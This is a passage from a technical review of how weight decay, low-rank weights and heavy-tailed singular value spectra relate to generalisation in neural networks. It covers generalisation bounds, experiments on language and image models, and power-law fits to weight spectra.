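*Towards Better Generalization* applies parameter counting to networks with n-dimensional inputs, one hidden layer of m units and one output. Because the weights are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible networks, so the paper uses the pseudo-dimension instead of the number of networks. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of input points for which, with a suitable fixed level for each point, every pattern of outputs above and below those levels can be produced by some choice of weights. For these networks it is at most about mn·ln m.

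If the first weight matrix, of size m × n, has rank k, it factors into two thin matrices, giving a three-layer network with about k(m+n) parameters and a pseudo-dimension of at most about k(m+n)·ln m. For a rank of one or two, the bound on the generalisation gap falls from order √(mn·ln m·ln N/N) to order √((m+n)·ln m·ln N/N), where N is the number of training examples.

The MNIST network in the paper has 32,768 hidden units and 784 inputs, so the change makes the bound 28 times smaller. With 9,000 training examples and the unspecified constant set to one, the improved bound is still about 19L², where L is the largest output the network can produce. That is more than the 4L² that the squared error can reach if the labels lie in the same range.

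The theorem also assumes that every batch gradient is exactly zero. Unless all the training inputs are parallel, only a network that gives the same output for every input can satisfy this. Chen, Yi and Yang don't extend the bound to networks whose batch gradients are small but nonzero.

Their experiments measured the generalisation gap directly, as test error minus training error. The gap was smallest at λ = 0.05 on housing prices and at λ = 1 on MNIST. In the housing runs, weight decay also raised the training error, so a smaller gap did not necessarily mean better predictions. The plots show the gap's absolute value, and the gap changed sign during training, so some of the smallest values only mark points where the test and training errors crossed.

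### Bounds for matrices that are only nearly low rank

Trained layers rarely have exact low rank, and a bound based on exact rank counts a very weak direction as a full one. Ledent and colleagues replace the rank of each layer with

S_p = Σ(σ_i/σ_1)^p, for some p between 0 and 2

S_p is the Schatten quasi-norm raised to the power p and divided by σ_1^p. It equals the exact rank at p = 0 and the stable rank at p = 2. For p between 0 and 2, a direction with a small singular value counts as a fraction of one with a large singular value. For a 100×100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, S_p is 100 at p = 0, 10.9 at p = 1 and 1.99 at p = 2.

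The proof splits each matrix at a threshold t. Suppose the Schatten quasi-norm is at most Q, so that Σσ_i^p ≤ Q^p.

1. At most (Q/t)^p singular values exceed t. They form a matrix of exact low rank, with about (m+n)(Q/t)^p free parameters.
2. The remaining singular values form a matrix with small energy, at most t²·min(m, n). A classical argument bounds its complexity by its energy times B²/ε², where B is the length of the longest input and ε is the error one tolerates in the output.
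3. Lowering t shrinks the second contribution and raises the first. At the best t, the total is about (m+n)(QB/ε)^(2p/(p+2)), up to logarithms.

This total plays the part of ln M in the bound for a finite list. For a network of L layers, let F be the length of the longest input times the product of all the layers' spectral norms. A layer between widths w and w′ then contributes

F^(2p/(p+2)) · S_p^(2/(p+2)) · (w + w′)^(1 + p/(p+2))

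and the gap is at most of the order of √(L/N) times the square root of the sum of these terms. (This leaves out logarithms, smaller terms and a factor for the steepness of the loss.) The bound holds for every p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training. At p = 0, the number of examples needed for a network of width w and rank r grows like rwL², instead of the w²L² that counting all the parameters gives.

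The factor F limits how much a layer's weak directions can tighten the bound. For the example matrix, the term is 20,000 at p = 0 and about 5,750·F^(2/3) at p = 1, so p = 1 gives a better bound only if F is below about 6.5. An input with 100 entries of size one has length 10, so F is at least 10 even if every layer has a spectral norm of 1. The best choice is then p = 0, which counts all 100 directions in full.

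Ledent and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, holding the spectral norm of every weight matrix at 1. The best p was often 0 for the convolutional layers, partly because a convolution repeats its filter across the image and so has a larger spectral norm as a map on the whole image. The best p was more moderate for the fully connected layers, so their approximate low rank did improve the bound.

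Their other tests used fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 300 to 700. They encouraged low rank by putting four linear layers before each nonlinear one and by choosing the strongest weight decay that still gave 90% accuracy. In both sets of tests, their bounds were lower than competing bounds and grew more slowly with width, while the true generalisation gap on MNIST stayed about constant. However, they plotted only the leading term of each bound, without constants or logarithms, so the plots can be used to compare the bounds but not to limit the error. They concede that the bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

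Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2025) prove a separate bound for low-rank layers, which has a different weakness. According to Ledent and colleagues, it contains a constant, probably at least 11, raised to the power of the depth. With a constant of 11 and eight layers, this factor is about 214 million. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a better proof would remove the factor.

### How small the tail would have to be

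The same split gives a condition on the relative tail energy. For one linear layer with margin γ, keep the r strongest directions and treat the rest as the low-energy part. Up to constants and logarithms,

gap ≤ √(r(m+n)/N) + (‖W‖B/γ)·√(τ_r/N)

Suppose a 512×512 layer is trained on 50,000 examples with a margin of 1. Its weights have an energy of 512, as they would after a typical random initialisation, and each input has 512 entries of size one. To limit the gap to 50 percentage points, with half from each term, r can be at most 3 and τ_3 at most 1.2%, so three of the 512 directions would have to hold almost 99% of the energy. In the pretrained language-model layers that Altaf measured, it took roughly 59% of the directions to hold 90% of the energy.

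If weight decay cuts the layer's energy tenfold while the margin stays the same, the permitted tail rises to 12%. Smaller weights therefore relax the condition on the tail but not the condition on r.

Depth makes the conditions much stricter. For ten layers of width 512, the quantity to compare with N in the p = 0 bound is 10 × 10 × 1,024 × r, which is 102,400 even if every layer has rank one, or twice the number of examples. Other layers can also amplify the error from truncating one layer. If nine layers have a spectral norm of 2, the permitted tail energy in the tenth shrinks by a factor of 262,144.

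These calculations show that known theorems can't establish that low rank improves generalisation for the layers that ordinary weight decay produces, but they don't rule it out. Ledent and colleagues also note that most research on rank in trained networks finds low-rank features, whereas their bounds require low-rank weights.

### Smaller batches, lower rank, better accuracy

The experiment that most directly links rank to test accuracy varied the batch size. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, choosing the learning rate and weight decay so that every network fitted its training data perfectly. As the batch size fell, average rank fell and test accuracy rose steadily. They hypothesise that, among networks that fit the training data perfectly, those of lower rank do better on new data. But they call the effect on generalisation marginal and don't consider low rank necessary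 for good performance.

Matching the training fit was sensible because it rules out the possibility that some networks learned less, but other explanations remain. Earlier studies, which Galanti and colleagues cite, had already found that networks trained with small batches generalise better, and one common explanation is the noise in their gradients. The runs with smaller batches also took more steps and so went through more total decay. Any of these differences could raise test accuracy even if low rank had no effect.

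### Decay in language models

Kobayashi and colleagues also varied the feed-forward decay of their Pile models separately from the attention decay and measured perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The standard errors are at most 0.05.

| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
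| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 gives the lowest perplexity in every row, but the gain over no attention decay is less than 1%. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some pressure towards low rank is useful. As λ rises to 0.25, the rank of the attention products keeps falling but perplexity gets worse, and in the first three rows it ends up slightly higher than with no attention decay.

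Feed-forward decay lowers perplexity more than attention decay does. Raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowers perplexity by 3% to 4% at every level of attention decay. The larger benefit therefore appears in layers where decay doesn't act as a nuclear-norm penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), who found that truncating feed-forward matrices after training improved reasoning, while truncating attention matrices mostly hurt it.

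Han and colleagues asked a different question, namely how well a pretrained model learns from further training, which they call plasticity. They pretrained models at many values of λ, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning tasks, five tests of language understanding and common sense, and one safety task. The best decay for later fine-tuning was often higher than the best one for pretraining itself:

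| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The trade-off is clearest in the longer OLMo-2 run, where validation loss rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Perplexity was about 10% higher at λ = 1.0 than at 0.1, yet the models trained with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning. This advantage persisted when Han and colleagues varied the pretraining learning rate and the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

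Stronger weight decay may improve generalisation for three reasons. It made the models' internal features easier to use, so a linear classifier trained on those features sorted film reviews and news topics more accurately. The classifier's accuracy correlated strongly with the models' performance after fine-tuning. Stronger decay also narrowed the difference between validation and training loss. Finally, lower-rank attention may keep a model from fitting noise in its pretraining text, though this is a conjecture.

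The conjecture that low rank improves generalisation has the weakest support of the three. At λ = 1.0, the best value for most of the models, only one of the two attention products in the OLMo-2 model had lost much rank. The experiments changed rank only by changing weight decay, which also altered the features and the overfitting. They are good evidence that the usual default of 0.1 is too low for models that will be fine-tuned, but they provide little evidence about why.

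### Random labels

The largest gains from a low-rank penalty come from training on corrupted data. Andriianov and colleagues gave between 10% and 60% of the training examples random labels and measured accuracy on clean test data. They compared their spectral weight decay with an ordinary L2 form of decay. The image networks, one fully connected and one recurrent, learned from only 3,000 MNIST digits. The text tests fine-tuned part of BERT, a pretrained language model, and both penalties there acted on the change from the pretrained weights. With 60% random labels, the average test accuracies over five draws of the labels were:

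| Test | No penalty | L2 | Spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| MNIST, recurrent | 51.7% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| BERT, AG News | 44.1% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| BERT, DBpedia-14 | 73.7% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 41.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 29.8% | 38.6% | 42.8% |

The gain over L2 is 17.8 percentage points on the fully connected network, but on BERT it averages 3.2 points and is at most 4.6. Ordinary L2 already provides most of the protection on BERT (34 points on AG News), although it has no preference for low rank.

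The advantage mostly shrinks with less corruption. On the fully connected network with 10% random labels, results with spectral decay and with no penalty have the same average and spread to two decimals, so the tuning apparently chose a coefficient at or near zero. On clean data, both spectral decay in language models and González-Martínez and Liu's penalty in a vision transformer slightly reduced performance.

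This pattern makes sense if fitting random labels takes more directions than fitting real ones, as it did in the middle layers of Yunis's image classifier. A penalty on weak directions would then hinder memorisation more than it hinders learning. On clean data there is less to memorise, and the penalty removes directions the network could use.

Low rank clearly helps when the right answer is a low-rank matrix. In another test, Andriianov and colleagues recovered a 128×128 matrix of rank 16 from 7,680 noisy measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has 16,384 entries but only 3,840 free parameters. Even without noise, the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm that fits the measurements would capture only about 47% of the true matrix's energy on average, because a preference for small weights leaves unmeasured directions at zero. A preference for low rank can do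 better because there are twice as many measurements as free parameters.

There are three reasons for caution about the label results. First, networks usually learn the real pattern before they memorise bad labels, so stopping earlier might recover part of the gain. Andriianov and colleagues excluded early stopping because practitioners often lack clean validation data, but they tuned the penalties on clean validation data. Second, their accuracy tables don't include the rank of these networks, so the link to rank is an inference from the form of the penalty. Third, subtracting from every singular value also lowers the norm of the weights, so the spectral and L2 networks may have ended with different norms.

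### What else weight decay changes

The weight norm is the most obvious confounder. It appears separately from τ_r in the single-layer bound, and a smaller norm improves the bound at any rank. In a network without normalisation, smaller weights also make the output less sensitive to changes in the input, which can improve predictions on noisy data. Krogh and Hertz explain the benefit of decay by this shrinkage alone, without any change in rank beyond what the inputs impose.

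The effective learning rate is a less obvious confounder. If a layer feeds into a normalisation step, as the key and query layers do under QK-norm, its gradient G is perpendicular to W and the norm of G is proportional to 1/‖W‖. One SGD step turns W by an angle of about η‖G‖/‖W‖, so halving ‖W‖ makes each step turn it about four times as far.

Weight decay sets this angle. Each step, decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖² of the layer's energy and the gradient adds η²‖G‖². When the two balance,

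angle per step ≈ η‖G‖/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ)

The angle is about 0.6 degrees with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. It is about 11 degrees at the strong end of Galanti and colleagues' decay sweep, where η = 1.5 and λ = 0.012. Changing λ in such a network therefore also changes how fast it learns. Andriianov and colleagues cite several analyses in which the benefit of decay comes partly from this effect.

Changing the batch size B also changes the gradient noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/B. Even at a fixed batch size, a higher effective learning rate makes the same noise move the weights further. Stronger decay also usually raises the training loss, so a narrower generalisation gap may only reflect a worse fit to the training data.

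### An experiment that would isolate rank

An experiment that isolates the effect of rank would have to change the spectrum directly while holding the batch size, learning rate, decay, number of steps and weight norm fixed. Mehendale and Chopra came close when they capped the rank of one matrix in their grokking transformers. The cap didn't make the networks generalise sooner. This is evidence against low rank as a cause of generalisation, but it comes only from arithmetic tasks.

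A version for ordinary networks could use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same initial weights and data order in every arm. Every hundred steps, the experimenter would compute the SVD of each weight matrix and edit its singular values:

- In the concentrating arm, subtract a constant from each singular value, stopping at zero, and rescale the matrix to its previous Frobenius norm.
- In the flattening arm, add the same constant and rescale.
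- In the control arm, add a random matrix as large as the concentrating arm's edit, then rescale.

For the 2×2 example with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, a constant of 1 gives 6.91 and 1.50 in the concentrating arm, and 6.52 and 2.74 in the flattening arm. The energy stays at 50 in both, but the weak direction's share changes from 10% to 4.5% in the concentrating arm and 15% in the flattening arm. The experimenter would record the angle per step, because the edits could still change gradient size, and compare networks at equal training loss. The runs would need several constants and random seeds, with both clean and partly random labels. If low rank itself helps, then as the constant grows, test error should fall in the concentrating arm and rise in the flattening arm. If it only helps against memorisation, this pattern should appear only with partly random labels.

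An experiment that varies effective rank cannot hold every norm fixed, because the Schatten norms together determine the singular values. Concentrating the spectrum at a fixed Frobenius norm raises the spectral norm and lowers the nuclear norm. This matters less in layers that feed into normalisation, since their scale doesn't affect the output. For other layers, experimenters should compare at a fixed Frobenius norm and again at a fixed spectral norm, and trust only the differences that appear in both.

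## Is a heavy-tailed spectrum the same as low rank?

A heavy-tailed spectrum has a few very large singular values and many intermediate ones, with no clear break between strong and weak directions. Such a matrix is close to low rank only if its singular values fall quickly enough, and in most of the layers researchers have measured, they seem to fall too slowly.

### From random noise to a long tail

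Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared histograms of squared singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur curve, using published networks such as the 2012 image classifier AlexNet and small networks they trained themselves. They model a layer as random noise plus a learned part, and they sort spectra into "5+1" phases according to how much the learned part dominates. They produced all of the phases in MiniAlexNet, a smaller version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, by changing the training settings.

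| Phase | Histogram of squared singular values | Setting that produced it in MiniAlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur curve | Batches of 250 or more |
| Bleeding-out | A few values lie just past the upper edge | Batches of 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | A random bulk plus clearly separate outliers | Batches of 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a long tail | Batches between 32 and 2 |
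| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko–Pastur curve fits well | Batches of 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many values are at zero | Extreme weight decay |

A network can have learned something even if its spectrum is in the random-like phase. In a 1,000×1,000 matrix of random entries with variance 1, the largest singular value is about 63. Adding one learned direction to such an N×M matrix produces an outlier only if the direction's strength exceeds (NM)^(1/4), which is about 32 here. A learned direction can therefore be about half as strong as the strongest noise direction without being visible in the histogram.

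Small networks tended to stop at bulk+spikes. In a network with 512 units per layer, one layer's largest squared singular value more than doubled during training and its stable rank halved, but the random bulk kept about the same width. By contrast, Martin and Mahoney found no Marchenko–Pastur curve that fitted even the bulk of AlexNet's 4,096×4,096 layer. Nearly all of these layers kept full rank, and Martin and Mahoney warn that for a well-trained layer "there may be no good low-rank approximation".

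The batch-size experiment didn't control for the number of training steps. Every run used a learning rate of 0.01, no weight decay, and at most 100 epochs, but a run with batches of 2 took 250 times as many steps per epoch as one with batches of 500. Training accuracy also fell once batches grew beyond about 100. The spectra at large batches may look random partly because those runs had changed their initial weights so little. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, repeated the experiment with every run reaching a training loss below 0.01. They still saw the full range of phases, so poor fitting can't be the whole explanation.

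### Fitting the exponent

To describe a heavy tail with one number, researchers fit a power law to the squared singular values x above some cut-off x_min:

p(x) = ((a − 1)/x_min)·(x/x_min)^(−a), for x ≥ x_min

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. If k values lie above the cut-off, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

a = 1 + k / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

The estimate depends only on the average of log(value / cut-off) over the values above the cut-off. An average of 0.5 gives a = 3, and an average of 1 gives a = 2.

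The cut-off is hard to choose because setting it too low includes values that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimate, and setting it too high leaves few values, which makes the estimate noisy. With 100 independent values and a = 3, the standard error is about 0.2. Martin and Mahoney use a standard method by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which tries many cut-offs and keeps the one where the fitted and observed distributions agree best. In *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) instead fit the upper half of the spectrum.

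The upper-half rule gives a plausible exponent even when there is no power law. For a large random square matrix, the average log ratio of the upper half to the median is about 0.89, so the estimate is a ≈ 2.1, even though the spectrum has a sharp upper edge and no tail. A fitted exponent is evidence of a heavy tail only if the power law also fits better than the alternatives, and it needs to be compared with a noise baseline, just as the measures of rank do.

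Martin and Mahoney tested their method for estimating the exponent on random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, for which theory predicts its value. The method worked well for very heavy tails, showed large errors from finite matrix size for moderate ones, and gave no reliable result for light ones. They trust it for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. They also compared the power law with a log-normal, an exponential, a stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off. The best fit was always a power law, with or without the cut-off.

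That comparison is less decisive than it seems because the tails are short. If the 100 largest squared singular values fall as i^(−0.5), which corresponds to a = 3, the first is only 10 times the hundredth. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that log-normal and truncated power-law tails can look the same as a pure power law in practice.

### When does a power law mean low rank?

Suppose the whole spectrum follows a power law, so that σ_i² = C·i^(−s). The number of squared singular values above x is the i at which C·i^(−s) = x, which is (C/x)^(1/s). Differentiating this count gives a density proportional to x^(−1−1/s), so

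a = 1 + 1/s

A slowly falling spectrum has a small s and a large a. The table lists the effective rank for 1,000 singular values that follow a pure power law.

| Spectrum | s | R_0.1 | R_0.01 | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 3 | 0.5 | 815 | 981 | 62 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 1 | 473 | 928 | 7.5 |
| Power law, a = 1.8 | 1.25 | 175 | 809 | 3.9 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 57 | 1.6 |
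| Random square matrix | – | 510 | 770 | 250 |

With 1,000 singular values, a heavy-tailed matrix with a = 3 has a quarter of the stable rank of random noise, but it is further from low rank by R_0.1. Its strongest directions stand out, but its weakest squared singular value is still 3% of its largest. A random square matrix has many singular values near zero, and removing them barely changes the matrix. At this size, approximating a power-law matrix to the same accuracy takes fewer directions than approximating noise only if a is below about 2.03.

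The change happens around a = 2 because the sum of i^(−s) behaves differently on the two sides of s = 1. If s is above 1 (a below 2), the sum converges, so a fixed number of directions holds 90% of the energy however wide the layer is. At a = 1.5 that number is 6, for 1,000 singular values or a million. If s is below 1 (a above 2), the sum keeps growing, and in very wide layers R_0.1 approaches a fixed share of the width:

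R_0.1 ≈ 0.9^((a−1)/(a−2)) × width

This share is 81% at a = 3 and 59% at a = 2.25. At exactly a = 2, R_0.1 grows roughly as the width to the power 0.9, so its share of the directions falls from 47% at width 1,000 to 30% at width 100,000. When a is close to 2, layers of ordinary width are far from the limit, so the change is gradual for them, as the table shows.

Liu and colleagues prove that on an exact power law, R_ε never rises as s increases. They also give an upper bound for s above 1. In the a = 1.5 example, the bound is 7 and the true value is 6.

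Most fitted exponents are in the range where a heavy tail does not imply low rank. Martin and Mahoney fitted 32 fully connected layers from image classifiers trained on ImageNet and 82 layers from language-processing networks, and over 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4. Only three of the ImageNet layers had an exponent below 2, all in VGG networks and none lower than 1.95. Even with a = 1.95, a 4,096-wide layer that followed a pure power law would need about a third of its directions to hold 90% of its energy. The 4,096×4,096 layer in AlexNet had a = 2.25, and under a pure power law it would need about 2,650 directions, compared with about 2,090 for noise.

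These conversions from exponent to rank are only illustrations, because real fits cover just the part of the spectrum above the cut-off. Suppose the 100 largest of 1,000 singular values follow a power law with a = 3. R_0.1 is 83 if the other 900 are zero and 892 if they all equal the 100th, although the fitted exponent is the same in both cases.

An exponent well below 2 implies low effective rank if the fit covers enough of the top of the spectrum. For example, if a = 1.5 in the top 100, each of the remaining 900 values has at most a ten-thousandth of the energy of the strongest direction, so R_0.1 is between 6 and 11 whatever those values are. An exponent above 2 is little evidence about rank either way. Anyone who has the singular values to fit a power law can calculate R_ε directly instead.

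### Where heavy tails might come from

One proposed cause is multiplicative noise in SGD. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, analyse linear regression with weight decay. For a single weight w, with input x and target y, one SGD step is

w ← (1 − ηλ − ηx²)w + ηxy

The factor that multiplies w at each step depends on the random input. Most steps shrink w, but an unusually large input makes the factor less than −1, which increases the magnitude of w. Several such inputs in a row can make w very large.

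A simplified case shows how a power law arises. Suppose each step doubles the weight's size with probability 1/4 and halves it with probability 3/4, then adds a little noise. The weight shrinks on average on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't grow without limit. The chance that it exceeds a large size t falls roughly as t^(−k), where k solves ¼·2^k + ¾·2^(−k) = 1. This gives k = log₂3 ≈ 1.58, so the weight has a heavy tail even though the noise is bounded. Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove that the long-run distribution of the weights in the regression problem is always heavy-tailed if the inputs can take any value. They extend the argument to more general models and optimisers, including Adam.

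The theorem describes how often weights become large as training continues, whereas a spectrum is a histogram of one matrix's singular values at one moment. The two would be linked if the large weights gave the matrix heavy-tailed entries, because a matrix with independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed entries has a heavy-tailed spectrum. But Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that the entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed, even when the spectra are. I think this rules out the present form of the multiplicative-noise explanation for the spectra.

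Martin and Mahoney's explanation is that training encodes correlations in the data in the weights at every scale, with small batches capturing finer detail. In one version of this idea, the power law comes from the data. Hodgkinson and colleagues show that if the covariance in their model has a power-law spectrum and the network's own contribution has a lighter tail, the trained features have the same exponent as the covariance. If only the data mattered, all architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents.

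The exponent must depend partly on the architecture or the training recipe. The last layer of each of Martin and Mahoney's image classifiers produces scores for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, yet the fitted exponents for these layers range from 2.07 in VGG-19 to 4.48 in Inception v3. The data probably matter too. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Meng and Yao that the difficulty of a classification task can influence the spectrum.

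Large steps are another candidate, since they could build up a tail even without gradient noise. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained the same two-layer network on the same kind of artificial data with four recipes:

- Gradient descent on all the data at once, with a learning rate of 5, left the spectrum as it was at initialisation.
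- SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 also left it unchanged.
- SGD with a learning rate of 22 produced one outlier, whose direction matched the structure of the data.
- Adam with a learning rate of 0.092 produced a heavy tail.

(Their network divides its output by the square root of its width, so these rates are not comparable with ordinary ones.)

The training recipe clearly matters, and a large step can pull a direction out of the bulk. But the only run without gradient noise also used a moderate learning rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether large steps alone would produce a heavy tail. Plausibly, many large steps would each add an outlier, and the outliers would merge into a tail. Testing this would require full-batch runs at several large learning rates, with both gradient descent and Adam.

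### The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model

Hodgkinson and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need heavy-tailed entries. It relies on eigenvalue repulsion, the tendency of a random matrix's eigenvalues to avoid each other. (The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squared singular values of W.) A symmetric 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q has eigenvalues that differ by √((p − r)² + 4q²). They are equal only if both p = r and q = 0, so nearly equal eigenvalues are rare. If the matrix has to be diagonal, q is always zero, so the eigenvalues are equal whenever p = r and the repulsion disappears.

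Restricting the eigenvectors therefore weakens repulsion. In the model, the joint density of the N eigenvalues contains the factor |λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/N) for every pair, where λ_i here means an eigenvalue. The parameter κ measures the strength of the repulsion:

- For an unstructured symmetric matrix, κ is N.
- For a matrix made of independent m×m blocks along the diagonal, κ is about m − 1.
- For a diagonal matrix, κ is 0.

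When κ grows without limit as the matrix grows, the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. When κ stays finite, the spectrum has a tail instead of a sharp upper edge. The name comes from physics, where weak repulsion corresponds to a high temperature.

For feature matrices, which hold inner products between a network's internal responses to different examples, the model gives a true power law with

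a = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1)

where γ, between 0 and 1, plays the role of the matrix's aspect ratio. At γ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 + κ/2, so it is below 2 only when κ is below 2. For weight matrices, the tail in the model is a power law with an exponential cut-off. In that case κ is a better guide to effective rank than a fitted exponent. As κ approaches zero, most of the squared singular values end up near zero, and the density of the few larger ones falls roughly as e^(−x)/x, up to scale. With κ = 0.001 and γ = 0.3255, about 0.3% of the directions hold 90% of the energy. In this model the most extreme tails do mean low rank, and moderate ones need not.

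The model fits the spectra well. Hodgkinson and colleagues matched the phases in MiniAlexNet by setting κ to infinity for the early ones and to 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 for the later ones. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) fits a version of the model with four adjustable parameters to the last layers of a ResNet-50 and of Pythia-12B, a language model.

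One weakness is that κ is fitted to the spectrum. A stronger test would calculate κ from the measured structure of a layer's singular vectors, then check the spectrum it predicts. The derivation for weights also covers only a last layer that solves a least-squares problem with an L2 penalty. MiniAlexNet's fitted layer and most of the layers in Martin and Mahoney's survey were trained with other losses or are elsewhere in the network. I think the repulsion argument is the most promising of these explanations, mainly because it accounts for heavy-tailed spectra without requiring heavy-tailed entries, but the evidence so far shows only that it is compatible with the data.

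### What weight decay does to the exponent

Weight decay by itself changes neither the exponent nor the effective rank, because it scales every squared singular value and the cut-off by the same factor. Any effect must come from how decay combines with the gradients.

Weight decay could lower a in two ways. First, it erases the initial random weights, which otherwise remain as a bulk under the learned part. Second, where two decaying matrices multiply each other, as in attention, it subtracts a roughly constant amount from each singular value of the product, which makes the spectrum steeper. For example, if σ_i falls as i^(−0.25), then a = 3. Subtracting 0.2 from each value changes σ_1 from 1 to 0.8 and σ_100 from 0.32 to 0.12. The average slope between these two points corresponds to a ≈ 2.2, although the result is no longer an exact power law.

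Measurements of how weight decay affects the exponent are missing. Martin and Mahoney trained MiniAlexNet with and without an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0002 (0.0001 in their convention). The penalty lowered the stable rank and entropy of both fully connected layers further than training alone did, but they report no exponents for these runs. They also found that extreme decay leads to rank collapse, in which most of the exact rank disappears. In Hodgkinson and colleagues' derivation, an L2 penalty on the last layer changes the scale of the feature matrix but not κ, so their model gives no reason to expect a heavier tail from stronger decay.

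Fitting a to the matrices from the weight decay sweeps by Galanti and colleagues and by Yunis and colleagues would show whether weight decay raises or lowers a, provided the fit covers the same number of singular values in every run. If the fitting method chooses a new cut-off for each λ, a could change only because the fit moved to a different part of the spectrum.

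## Do heavy-tailed spectra predict generalisation?

A fitted exponent is little evidence about rank, but some researchers use it to judge how good a trained network is without running it on any data. This works fairly well among similar models of different sizes but often fails across architectures and training recipes. The most developed statistical explanation of the method leads to a score that is lowest for a flat spectrum.

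### Ranking models from their weights

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analysed hundreds of public models and compared four measures, each averaged over a model's layers:

- the log of the energy, Σσ_i²
- the log of σ_1²
- the weighted exponent, a·log σ_1²
- the log of Σσ_i^(2a), which also uses the fitted exponent a

Lower values of each measure should mean better models. For four families of image classifiers, they fitted a straight line between each measure and the reported test error. The table shows R², the share of the variation in error that the line accounts for.

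| Family | Models | Energy | σ_1² | Weighted exponent | Σσ_i^(2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These are strong results, but the exponents add little to the plain norms except in the largest family. The models within a family differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are usually more accurate. All four measures rank the five ResNets perfectly by accuracy, but so does the number of layers.

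The unweighted exponent ranked models less well, but it was better at spotting a badly trained one. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a deficient dataset, and GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers, on a larger and better one. All four measures were lower for GPT (its weighted exponent was 7.0, against 9.6 for GPT2-small), which wrongly suggests that GPT is the better model. But many of GPT's layers had unweighted exponents far above 6, while no layer of GPT2-small exceeded 6.

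The definition of the weighted exponent is also flawed. If a layer feeds into a normalisation step, halving its weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but lowers the layer's weighted exponent by a·log 4. Weight decay changes the norms of such layers, so two networks can differ in this measure just because they were trained with different λ. And if σ_1 is below one, log σ_1² is negative, so a heavier tail raises the measure instead of lowering it.

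The interpretation of the exponent has changed. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) fitted nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures and associated smaller exponents with better generalisation. Of the exponents, 70–80% were between 2 and 4, and 10–20% were below 2. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the theory now treats exponents from 2 to 4 as a sign of good regularisation, those above 4 as a sign of under-training, and those below 2 as a sign of over-fitting and rank collapse. On this reading, low effective rank in a layer would suggest over-fitting.

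### Tests on language models

In a more controlled test, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022, *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, width, depth and number of training sentences. They compared 28 measures with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones.

Measures of the spectrum's shape, such as the exponent, generally tracked BLEU better than norms did. In fits of a power law with an exponential cut-off, the cut-off rate followed BLEU throughout training, in both underfitted and overfitted networks. Norms were better at predicting the generalisation gap, and often ranked the models in the opposite order to BLEU. Training error is far from zero in language tasks, so a model with a small gap can still perform poorly.

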